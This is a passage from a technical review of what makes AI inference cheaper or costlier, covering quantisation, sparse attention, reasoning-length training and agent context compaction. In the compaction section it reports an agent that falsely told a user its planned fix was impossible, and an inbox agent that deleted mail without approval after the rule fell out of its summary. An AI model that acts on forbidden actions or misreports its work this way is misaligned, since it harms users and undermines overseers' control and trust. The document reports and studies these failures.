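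DeepSeek reduced the time lost to this traffic by doing the arithmetic for some experts while data for others was still in transit. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that this made general inference 1.50 to 1.73 times faster than with strong existing software.

Using fewer weights per token can reduce quality on difficult work. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses 13 billion weights per token and DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion. At their highest reasoning settings, Flash matched Pro on several agent benchmarks but did worse on the more complex tasks. Better training can make up for some of this loss. Nemotron 3.5 Super solved 51.8% of SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, and beat NVIDIA's earlier Nemotron 3 Ultra, which uses about 4.6 times as many weights per token.

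### Lower-precision numbers

Another way to move less data is to store each number with fewer bits, called quantisation. NVIDIA's 4-bit format divides numbers into blocks of 16 and gives each block a shared 8-bit scale, for an average of 4.5 bits per number instead of 16. This also leaves more memory for caches, and recent chips can do arithmetic faster in 4-bit form.

To limit rounding errors, NVIDIA kept the most sensitive parts of Nemotron 3.5 Super at higher precision and briefly trained the 4-bit version to match the outputs of the 16-bit original. On the simulated agent workload, the 4-bit version had 2.43 times the throughput of the original. Its median score across 36 benchmarks was 99.6% of the original's. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, both versions solved 71.1%.

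Some scores fell by more than the median. The score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 76.9% to 73.8%. Accuracy on a test of telling similar items apart in a long context fell by about three points in every quantised setup NVIDIA tried, although three other long-context tests showed no clear change. The smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning kept 99.2% of its median score in 4-bit form, but its score on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that work through a command line, fell from 24.4% to 22.1%.

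Quantisation can also change how many tokens a model uses. On Terminal-Bench, the typical run of Nemotron 3.5 Super was almost the same length in both versions, but roughly 4.5% of runs never finished. Those runs used about 700,000 tokens each, compared with an average of about 66,000 for completed runs, so about a third of all tokens went to runs that produced nothing. With these runs included, the 4-bit version used 15.7% more tokens per attempt. If that held for a whole workload, the 2.43-fold gain in throughput would become a 2.1-fold gain in attempts per hour.

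The key-value cache can use fewer bits too. NVIDIA found that going from 8 bits to 4 would cut the cache's size by 44% and lower the median score from 99.5% to 99.4% of the original. It released the model with an 8-bit cache by default because the software for 8-bit caches was faster and more mature.

### Sparse attention

A model rarely needs every earlier token, so sparse attention selects a few of them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a two-stage design. A small component called the lightning indexer first scores every earlier token for its relevance to the token being processed. The main attention calculation then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, which is 1.6% of a 128,000-token context. Because the indexer still scores every earlier token, its work grows with the square of the context length, but each comparison takes much less computation than in the main attention.

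This reduces how much of the cache the chip reads, but the system still has to store all of it, because a later token might need any part.

The indexer could leave out something important. To test for this, DeepSeek compared an experimental sparse version of the model with its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, whose architecture differed only in its attention. DeepSeek found no substantial loss in performance on short or long tasks. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, the sparse version scored four points higher.

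DeepSeek-V4 reduces storage as well. Some of its layers merge the cache entries of every 4 tokens into one and then select from the merged entries. The layers in between merge the entries of every 128 tokens into one and use all the merged entries, of which there are fewer than 8,000 for a million tokens. Both types also keep the most recent 128 tokens in full. DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache.

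Merging entries can lose detail. It is hard to know how much this matters in V4, because DeepSeek changed the training data, the training method and other parts of the architecture at the same time.

### Hybrids with linear attention

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a state, a fixed amount of memory that the model updates after every token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention. For each new token, the model looks up what its state already holds for the token's key, compares it with the new value and writes in only the difference. Older information fades at rates the model controls.

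A fixed-size state can't hold everything, and *KVBuffer* (2026) notes that plain linear attention is worse than ordinary attention at retrieving details from long contexts. Developers therefore build hybrids in which most layers use linear attention and the rest keep a full cache. Kimi Linear, an earlier Moonshot model, has three linear layers for every full one. Its developers found that this ratio gave the best balance of speed and accuracy, according to *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026).

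Only full-attention layers count in the cache formula. Qwen3.6-27B uses full attention in 16 of its 64 layers. *Minima-KV* (2026) calculates that the model's cache takes 65,536 bytes per token, based on 4 key-value heads, 256 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number. The cache would be four times larger if every layer used full attention. Kimi K3 has 69 linear layers and 24 full-attention layers. Developers of the serving software SGLang put its cache at 27 KB per token, compared with 105 KB if all 93 layers kept a cache.

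The savings in time can be even larger. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) cites a test with a million tokens of context in which Kimi Linear took 1.84 milliseconds per output token, compared with 11.48 milliseconds for a model with full attention in every layer.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models use a similar design with another type of fixed-state layer, called Mamba-2. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that the Nano model had 3.3 times the throughput of Qwen3-30B-A3B and 2.2 times that of GPT-OSS-20B on one H200 chip, with 8,000 tokens of input and 16,000 of output. These comparisons are between whole models, so they don't isolate the effect of the hybrid design.

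### How far hardware contributes

A B200 has 2.4 times the memory of an H100, moves data 2.4 times as fast and does arithmetic about 2.3 times as fast. For the same model and format, that suggests each chip can process tokens roughly 2.4 times as fast, or faster still where the extra memory allows larger batches. The cost per token falls by less than that if the B200 costs more per hour. At 1.5 times the hourly cost, for example, a 2.4-fold gain in speed cuts the cost per token by a factor of 1.6.

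NVIDIA announced the two chips two years apart, so speed increased by a factor of about 1.5 per year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 5–10 per year, which would mean most of the decline comes from better models and software.

That comparison probably understates hardware's role, since some software savings, such as those from 4-bit arithmetic, need new hardware. DeepSeek stores V4's experts in 4-bit form, but the chips it describes do mixed 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic no faster than pure 8-bit arithmetic.

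Connections between chips also affect speed, especially for mixture-of-experts models. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast DeepSeek-V3 could generate tokens for each user if communication between chips were the main limit. The ceiling was 67 tokens per second with a standard 400-gigabit network and about 1,200 with NVIDIA's GB200 system, which links 72 chips at 900 GB per second. They describe the GB200 figure as purely theoretical, and long contexts would lower both.

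### Why savings do not always multiply

Gains in token use, price and success rate multiply, but savings within the price of a token often don't. Singh gives an example with Llama-3-70B, one user and 512,000 tokens of context:

| Change | Weights moved per token | Cache moved per token | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 GB | 168 GB | 1.00× |
| Keep half the cached tokens | 140 GB | 84 GB | 1.37× |
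| Store the cache in 2 bits | 140 GB | 21 GB | 1.91× |
| Both | 140 GB | 10.5 GB | 2.05× |

The combined gain cannot exceed 2.2×, even with no cache at all, because the chip still has to move the weights. Multiplying the separate gains would give 2.63×, which is too high.

The same technique can produce very different speedups depending on the test. At 128,000 tokens of context, a 2-bit cache makes generating text 1.25 times faster for one user but 4.8 times faster for a batch of 32, since caches make up most of the traffic in the batch.

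Techniques can also interfere with each other. In a hybrid model, one saved Mamba-2 state uses as much memory as the cache for about 4,000 tokens, so the system saves states only at wide intervals. When NVIDIA combined prefix caching with speculative decoding, the model sometimes had to reprocess thousands of tokens from the last saved state before it could start drafting. Saving one extra state near the end of the prompt reduced the reprocessing to 16 tokens. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, another serving program, also calls prefix caching the hardest part of supporting that model's hybrid design.

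### What throughput tests can show

A throughput test can measure how cheaply a system produces a given number of tokens under stated conditions. NVIDIA's main test, for instance, fixed each turn at 2,048 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens, then measured the highest total throughput at which each user still received at least 50 tokens per second. Such a test is a fair comparison of two methods of serving the same model, but it doesn't involve completing any task.

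Two versions of a model can be equally fast but differ greatly in what they can do with a long context. During the development of Nemotron 3.5 Super, training on software engineering data lowered its score on a million-token retrieval test to 33.5, and a short round of further training raised it back to 81.0. The architecture didn't change, so a throughput test would have shown no difference.

Small losses in accuracy also compound over a long task. If any error makes the task fail, raising the error rate from 0.10% to 0.15% of steps lowers the success rate on a 693-step task from 50% to 35%. A cheaper version of a model with that higher error rate and 2.4 times the throughput would complete only 1.7 times as many tasks.

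NVIDIA tested its 4-bit models on agent tasks, which is better evidence than throughput alone. The longest was BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, on which Nemotron 3.5 Lightning used about 140,000 tokens per attempt and scored 39.5% in both formats. Most of the other agent tests took fewer than 80,000 tokens. These tests don't show whether the same savings hold for work that takes millions of tokens.

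Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell the products involved. NVIDIA sells chips, DeepSeek sells access to its models, and Singh works for Dell, which sells servers. The arithmetic is easy to check, but a seller can choose the workload, the rival models and the minimum speed. For example, NVIDIA found that Nemotron 3.5 Super had 1.9 times the throughput of Qwen3.8 Flash-Next on a workload with long shared histories, which suits a model with a small cache. Outsiders can run these open models on other workloads, but for closed models such as Claude Fable 5.2, they can usually see only the price, which may not reflect the cost of serving.

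## Training experiments on reasoning length and productive run length

More efficient serving makes each token cheaper, but the number of tokens a model writes depends largely on its training. In describing its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) notes that early training gives a model broad knowledge but does not specify how it should allocate computation when it works. The model learns to reason in a later stage, reinforcement learning.

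In this stage the model attempts each training problem several times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to write as it did in the better ones. A common method called GRPO compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

**advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards**

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Depending on the reward and the training problems, this can teach a model to reach the same answer in fewer tokens or to use many more tokens productively.

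### Rewards that penalise length

The usual way to shorten reasoning is to subtract a little from the reward for every token. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the standard version, in which γ is a small number:

**reward = 1 − γ × length if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong**

Suppose γ takes off 0.01 for every thousand tokens, and the model makes four attempts at a problem:

| Tokens written | Advantage if all four are correct | Advantage if only the longest is wrong |
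|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | +1.34 | +0.63 |
| 4,000 | +0.45 | +0.58 |
| 6,000 | −0.45 | +0.53 |
| 8,000 | −1.34 | −1.73 |

When every attempt is correct, the attempts differ only in length, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that difference however small γ is. Training then discourages some correct answers just for being long. If one attempt is wrong, length has little effect compared with correctness. The penalty is therefore strongest on problems the model already solves every time, where shortening answers is safest. Even so, *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply adding a length penalty to the correctness reward often makes models perform worse, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem.

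He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, let the model's own attempts decide whether to penalise length. Their method, CARE, splits the 16 attempts at each problem into a shorter and a longer half. If the shorter half is more accurate, the reward penalises length. If the longer half is more accurate, it rewards length, and if they tie, length has no effect. They compared this with ordinary training and with ALP, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes as a larger penalty on problems the model usually solves. For Qwen3-4B, the averages over four sets of mathematics problems were:

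| Training | Correct | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.7% | 11,078 |
| Reward for correctness only | 54.8% | 7,767 |
| ALP | 54.9% | 7,389 |
| CARE | 57.4% | 6,907 |

CARE cut the tokens by 38%, but training that rewarded only correctness also achieved about four fifths of that reduction. This is probably because the training cut off all reasoning at 6,144 tokens, so longer attempts had little chance of earning a reward. *DLER* (2025) supports this explanation. It used such a cut-off as its only penalty and found that the choice of training algorithm mattered more than the penalty's design.

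Some of the gain in accuracy may come from finishing more answers within the token limit, because He and colleagues stopped every test answer at 16,384 tokens. The original model averaged about 13,000 tokens on the three harder sets, so it probably hit the limit on many problems.

In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of adjusting a length penalty to the difficulty of the problem. They trained a 15-billion-parameter model twice with the same data and method. The first version reduced an answer's reward as it approached a 16,000-token limit. The second multiplied the penalty on a correct answer by the share of attempts that had solved the problem. For example, if one attempt in eight succeeded, a correct answer that would normally lose 0.5 lost only about 0.06.

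| Test | Before training | Fixed penalty | Difficulty-aware penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 73.3%, 16,600 tokens | 71.7%, 11,100 | 78.3%, 11,300 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 68.8%, 10,500 | 68.9%, 4,500 | 69.8%, 5,800 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 76.4%, 3,500 | 75.6%, 1,500 | 77.3%, 1,900 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 61.4%, 14,900 | 67.7%, 7,000 | 70.8%, 7,400 |

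The fixed penalty lowered two of the four scores, while the difficulty-aware penalty raised all four but used slightly more tokens. AIME has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points are weak evidence, but the programming results show the same pattern. Pardinas and colleagues did not train a version without a penalty, so it is unclear how much of the shortening the penalty caused.

The model saved tokens mostly by writing its reasoning more tersely. On AIME, the number of reasoning steps stayed about the same, but each step in a correct answer took about 35% fewer tokens.

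### What shorter reasoning can cost

Cutting more of the reasoning can sharply reduce a small model's accuracy. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested existing methods for shortening reasoning on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, which originally scored 40.7% with an average of 5,890 tokens. Removing the written reasoning lowered the score to 10.3% and the average to 1,156 tokens, while a method that ends the reasoning early lowered them to 16.0% and 1,891. Two gentler methods kept the original accuracy but saved only about a quarter of the tokens.

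Other results fall between these extremes. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) shortened answers on MATH-500 by a factor of about 2.4, with small losses in accuracy. *DLER* cut length by 55% using a small set of training problems, but accuracy fell on some tasks. Merging selected changes back into the original model recovered the accuracy and still cut length by 47%.

For a large model, the most informative comparison is between two versions of *DeepSeek-V3.2*. DeepSeek trained the main version under a length constraint to reduce costs, and removed the constraint for a second version, Speciale:

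| Test | Constrained | Speciale |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1%, 16,000 tokens | 96.0%, 23,000 |
| HMMT February 2025 (competition mathematics) | 92.5%, 19,000 | 99.2%, 27,000 |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad problems) | 78.3%, 27,000 | 84.5%, 45,000 |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.3%, 16,000 | 88.7%, 27,000 |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4%, 7,000 | 85.7%, 16,000 |

Speciale also incorporated techniques from DeepSeek's work on mathematical proofs, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference.

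The constrained version needs roughly a quarter to a half fewer tokens per correct answer in every row, but Speciale can need fewer when a task requires many consecutive correct answers. If a job consisted of ten problems like those in HMMT and a single error ruined it, the constrained version would finish 46% of such jobs and Speciale 92%. Including failed attempts, each finished job would take about 414,000 tokens with the constrained version and 293,000 with Speciale. Real agents can repair some errors, which would narrow the gap, but savings measured on single questions may not carry over to long tasks.

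Claims about closed models usually can't be checked this way. Meta trained Muse Spark with a penalty on reasoning tokens, a technique it calls thought compression. According to the personal blog monkfrom.earth, the model used 58 million output tokens on a set of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 120 million for GPT-5.4 and 157 million for Claude Opus 4.6. These totals don't show how much the penalty contributed to the lower total or how it affected accuracy, because the models differ in many other ways and the comparison includes no version of Muse Spark trained without the penalty.

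### When longer reasoning does harm

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises at first as reasoning gets longer and then falls, and that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe and found that errors clustered among extremely long responses, especially on the most complex questions.

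A model that is stuck also tends to keep writing, so the extra reasoning may not have caused the errors. He and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing 64 answers to the same question. On questions the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy was highest for answers close to the average length of a correct one, and fell for much shorter or longer ones. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference.

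They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with a direct penalty on length, and accuracy improved on many of the questions it had previously solved 25–50% of the time. But the training also rewarded correct answers, so shorter outputs may not account for all of the improvement.

With longer training under the same penalty, Qwen3-4B's answers first became shorter without losing accuracy, then began to lengthen again, mainly because its wrong answers grew. He and colleagues suspect that the penalty had damaged the model's ability to finish a solution. The size of the penalty may have contributed, since a correct answer of the maximum length earned no more reward than an immediate wrong one. Rewarding length made answers longer, as intended, but later in training the model increasingly repeated itself.

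Excess reasoning can end an agent's run early. DeepSeek observed that V3.2 often checked its work redundantly, especially on tasks that involved GitHub or controlling a web browser. The extra checking frequently pushed runs past the model's 128,000-token context window and lowered its scores.

### Adjustable effort

No single reasoning length suits every user, so some developers train models to work at several levels of effort. On FrontierMath, for example, Epoch AI compared o4-mini at high effort with GPT-5.2 at low effort.

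*BudgetThinker* (2025) describes one way to train a model to finish within a token budget. As the model writes, the system inserts eight special tokens that show how much of the budget remains, from seven eighths down to one eighth. The reward for length falls to zero once an answer exceeds its budget by a quarter, and the last phase of training mixes budgets of 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. The model can then plan to finish in time, which it can't do if software just cuts it off.

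Effort settings don't control length exactly. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) trained a small DeepSeek model and tested it at a quarter, half and all of its original length limit. Its answers averaged 714, 927 and 1,286 tokens, so a fourfold increase in the limit less than doubled the average. At every setting, wrong answers were longer than correct ones.

### Distillation

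Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because the model has to write every attempt itself. A method that takes less is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one. The smaller model uses less compute per token, and it can also use fewer tokens if the developer trains it only on concise solutions.

However, distillation can narrow a model's abilities. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 40,000 correct mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-14B got better at some tasks outside mathematics and programming and worse at others, while Gemma 3 12B got worse on every test outside mathematics. Both models also lost some skills under reinforcement learning, but less broadly.

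Cheng and colleagues explain the difference with a simple mathematical model in which an AI model first selects a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that leads to a correct answer and largely keeps the AI model's existing preferences among those strategies. Imitation strengthens only the strategies the teacher used, so it works better when teacher and student already approach problems in similar ways.

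Epoch AI also warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A distilled model that matches its teacher on short questions could therefore fall behind on long, unfamiliar tasks.

### Learning to use longer outputs

Extra tokens help only if the model can use them well. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord separates two effects of turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model. Scores rose somewhat even when the amount of reasoning was held fixed, but the larger gain came from the trained model's ability to use about 30 times as many tokens productively.

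The length allowed in training matters too. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time on training experiments and found that scores followed an S-shaped curve:

**score = *R* + (*A* − *R*) ÷ (1 + (*M* ÷ *C*)ᴮ)**

*R* is the score before training, *A* the ceiling, *C* the training compute and *M* the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. *B* sets how steeply the score rises. Raising the limit on output from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed the early gains but raised the ceiling. A developer relying on a short training run could therefore choose the 14,000-token limit, which would be worse for a long run.

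It is less clear how often reinforcement learning lets a model do new tasks rather than making it more reliable on tasks it could already do. Cheng and colleagues compared the share of problems that models solved in one attempt with the share they solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. Most often, especially in mathematics, training raised the one-attempt share but lowered the 1,024-attempt share. But on BoxNet, a planning task that Qwen3-14B had rarely solved, training raised the one-attempt share from 3.8% to 9.9% and the 1,024-attempt share from 34% to 51%.

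After training, the model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. The original model might have found some of these strategies with more attempts, so they were not necessarily new.

The choice of training tasks matters for agents. DeepSeek trained an early version of V3.2 only on artificial tool-using tasks, such as planning a trip under a list of constraints, and its scores rose substantially on three separate tests of tool use. Training only on search and programming didn't improve those scores.

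### The dispute over returns to reinforcement learning

If training mainly helps by letting models write more, each improvement makes every use of the model more expensive. Ord argues that this is largely what has happened, and that training will become too expensive to be an alternative.

Ord's argument starts from a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. The chart plots o1's AIME score against inference compute in one panel and training compute in the other, both on logarithmic axes that cover a factor of about 100. Over that range, more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more training raised it from about 33% to 66%. The training line is about half as steep, so Ord concludes that matching the gain from inference would take about 10,000 (100 × 100) times more training compute.

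The multiple depends on the shape of the curve. Extending a straight line between 33% and 66% gives a multiple of about 4,300. If the line is the middle of an S-curve, as Ord presumes, the gains slow towards either end and the multiple is about 11,000.

Ord checked the estimate against later models. OpenAI's chart for o3 shows a rise from about 26% to 88% on another version of AIME over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute. o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning. This fits the estimate, since 3 is roughly the square root of 10. o3 also needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, but this is weak support because it fits only if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, and Ord had no figure for this.

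The economic part of the argument doesn't depend on the exact multiple. When reinforcement learning made up about 1% of training compute, a tenfold increase in it raised the total by less than 10%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as the rest of training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI indicated that it had reached this point with Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord expects further gains to come mostly from using more reasoning tokens, which cost more the more the model is used.

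In a February 2026 reply for Epoch AI, Denain accepts that the gains come largely through longer outputs, but he would treat the 10,000 figure "with a grain of salt" because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, the chart has few data points, and outsiders don't know the details of the training. Better algorithms can also make the training line steeper. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best method improved more than twice as much as GRPO for each tenfold increase in compute, though the experiments were at a much smaller scale than the training of o1 or o3.

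A change of that size would greatly affect the multiple, which depends exponentially on the slope. If the training slope on OpenAI's chart doubled, it would match the inference slope, and the multiple would fall from 10,000 to 100. However, Khatri and colleagues' curves level off. With their best method, an 8-billion-parameter model levelled off at about 61%, and more training with that method would not take it much higher. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the training compute, so the returns depend on the underlying model as well as the algorithm.

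The exchange rate also may not apply to models that haven't been trained to reason at length, since Ord measured it on models that already could. An untrained model given 100 times as many tokens would not necessarily match a trained one, because it may not be able to use the extra tokens well. Denain adds that even if a new ability is expensive to use at first, its cost can fall quickly.

Ord's observation that early reasoning models gained mainly from longer outputs is better supported than any particular exchange rate. The 10,000-fold figure is for a few OpenAI models, mostly on one kind of mathematics problem. Cheng and colleagues found that curves fitted early in training predicted later scores well for some mixtures of tasks and poorly for others, which is a reason to be cautious about extending the 10,000-fold figure to agents.

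### Doing more in each pass

A model could also use fewer tokens by doing more of the work within each forward pass instead of writing it out. Epoch AI notes that what models can work out in a single pass appears to be growing exponentially, so tasks that once required long reasoning may come to need far fewer tokens. It adds that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to drive this trend, which may depend on larger models. If so, each token would cost more, and the total cost would fall by less than the token count.

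Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Model Efficiency*, measured the trade-off between model size and output length in models that answer questions about images. On one H100, a model with 8 billion parameters generated 128 tokens in 2.7 seconds, while a 2-billion-parameter model took 4.1 seconds to generate 256. On several benchmarks, the larger model answering briefly matched or beat the smaller one reasoning at length.

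With well-optimised software, the smaller model's speed advantage per token should be larger than in this test. The larger model took about 21 milliseconds per token, but an H100 can read 8 billion 16-bit weights from memory in about 5 milliseconds, so software overhead probably masked much of the difference in speed.

Agents may need less written reasoning than the mathematics results suggest, because they can try something and see the result. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 72–74% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified in every setting DeepSeek tested, including one with reasoning turned off. Even in that setting, the model still wrote code and tool calls, so it did not produce its answer in a single pass.

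## Experiments on context, memory and agent software

As an agent works, the results of its tool calls fill its context. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) found that tool outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn in preliminary tests with SWE-agent, an open-source coding harness. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open coding model, averaged 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on software engineering tasks. That is about 52,000 tokens per turn, most of which the model had probably read before.

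The harness controls how much of this history the model receives at each step. Giving it less can lower the cost, raise the success rate, or both, but some methods raise the success rate only by using more tokens.

### Performance as the context fills

Agents can start to fail long before their context windows are full. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave hard search questions to four large open models: GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The models had context windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens, and each agent had up to 100 turns to search, open pages and submit an answer.

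Accuracy fell sharply as runs got longer. Well before the context window was full, agents in long runs tended to give up or to submit a wrong answer that they had described as uncertain in their reasoning. On BrowseComp, Qwen3.5 ended 53% of its runs in one of these two ways, and it averaged only 22 tool calls per run.

Harder questions also take longer, which could produce the same pattern. To check this, Xia and colleagues ran each question five times. Even on questions the model usually got right, failed runs often ended with the model giving up or answering uncertainly. They also had a model label each step as progress or struggle. Runs with more struggle ended inconclusively more often than other runs of similar length, and so did longer runs compared with shorter ones that had a similar amount of struggle. Asking Qwen3.5 to keep searching only reduced the share of inconclusive endings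 from 53.4% to 53.0%. Shortening the context helped much more, which is the best evidence that the context itself was part of the problem.

Leading closed models seem to cope better with compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, varied the context length at which the harness compacted the context, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every setting on PaperBench, which involves reproducing machine learning papers, and ProgramBench, which involves rebuilding a program from its behaviour. The PaperBench score of an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rose from 38% at 160,000 tokens to about 60% at 260,000 and above.

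If a fuller context seriously hurt performance in this range, later compaction should have lowered the scores. But early compaction can lose information, so the two effects may have cancelled out. The experiment was small, with three papers, two programs and two runs of each per setting. The contexts it tested filled at most 38% of the million-token windows of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so it is weak evidence about contexts near the limit.

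Mittal found that agents did worse with a shorter context. In one condition, agents carried out the same operations over the same number of turns, but saw only a short record of their state and the most recent history. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and 50% with the shortened one. Mittal concludes that the number of steps matters more than the length of the context. The experiment used mostly 2024 models on synthetic tasks. The shortened history also removed the agents' own earlier reasoning, so the result may mainly show that a poor summary is worse than a long history.

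### One compaction cycle

Most harnesses compact the context when it is 90–95% full, according to Salle and colleagues. To do this, the harness asks the model to summarise its work so far, then starts a new context with the standing instructions, the summary and sometimes the last few messages. The new prompt no longer matches the cached prefix. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that whatever the summary omits is unavailable to the model for the rest of the session.

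*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) examines a session in which a simulated user asked a coding agent why text copied from a terminal program contained stray spaces and line breaks, and requested a fix for one case. The agent, which ran on the open model Qwen3.8-27B, read through unfamiliar code and chose a solution, but stated this decision only in its reasoning. After its first compaction, which came before it had built anything, it built a workaround instead and wrongly told the user that the original solution was impossible.

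Woolford and Suzuki then restarted the session many times from just before the compaction. With compaction switched off, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. They also compared three ways of compacting, with 35 runs each. In the harness's standard method, the model wrote a summary under headings such as progress, key decisions and next steps, without seeing the earlier reasoning. Their own method kept every user message and all the agent's visible text word for word instead of summarizing them, reduced each tool call to a short record, and let the agent search the full history. With this method the agent kept to its plan about twice as often as with the standard summary or a popular alternative.

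The advantage remained even when the search tool could not retrieve the old reasoning, probably because the agent's visible remarks and actions still implied the plan. This is a single case, and the researchers were testing their own method. However, a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, showed the same advantage.

*KVMem* (2026) explains why any summary risks losing information the agent will need. The model has to choose what to keep before it knows what later steps will require. If two different histories lead to the same summary, the agent can't answer a later question that depends on the difference between them. A longer summary reduces this risk but takes up more of the space that compaction was supposed to free.

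*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, found that only Gemini CLI checked its summaries, by running an extra turn in which the model looks for missing information. Mini-swe-agent had no compaction and crashed when the context overflowed.

Omitting a rule from a summary can do more damage than omitting a fact. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent tidying an email inbox was told not to delete anything without approval. It broke this rule in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the rule was missing from the summary. Repeating the rule in the user's next message reduced the number of sessions with violations to 13.

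### How compaction affects success

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from compressing an agent's history, using 200 tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs. They stopped a successful run partway through and had one of 12 models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The original agent then continued from the compressed version and was allowed no more actions than the successful run had needed to finish.

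The agent completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12 models at compressing. The limit on actions probably explains part of the loss, since an agent that took a longer route would fail even if it had forgotten nothing.

The timing of the compaction had opposite effects on search and coding. For coding, Chen and colleagues also tested the agent with no history at all, starting either from the files as they stood at that point or from the original files:

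| Point of compaction | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, current files only | Coding, original files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the run | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

In a search task, the evidence exists mainly in the context, so summarizing late can lose more of it. A coding agent saves much of its progress in files, which it can reread. At the 75% point, the partly finished files alone added 56 percentage points, and the summary added another 14. At the 25% point, the summary gave no benefit.

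Chen and colleagues also found two typical failures. When the summary left out earlier progress, the agent often repeated work until it ran out of actions. When the summary presented a guess as fact, the agent tended to stop too soon.

Repeated compaction sometimes does little harm when the work is saved on disk. In the experiment by Salle and colleagues, the GPT models went through an average of 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lowest threshold, yet GPT-5.4 scored about as well as it did with one or two compactions. But the scores did not reflect everything the summaries lost. ProgramBench forbids agents from copying the original program, using the internet or basing their work on the original. On average, the first summary left out one of these three rules, and about two were missing by the tenth compaction.

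### Deleting old tool outputs

Because tool outputs take up so much of the context, the simplest remedy is to delete the old ones. Lindenbauer and colleagues kept all of the agent's reasoning and actions but replaced each tool output from before the last ten turns with a short placeholder. They compared this with a summary method that waited until 31 turns had built up, had a model summarise the oldest 21 and kept the last ten in full. Three of their five setups on SWE-bench Verified gave these solve rates and average costs per issue:

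| Model | Full history | Old outputs deleted | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

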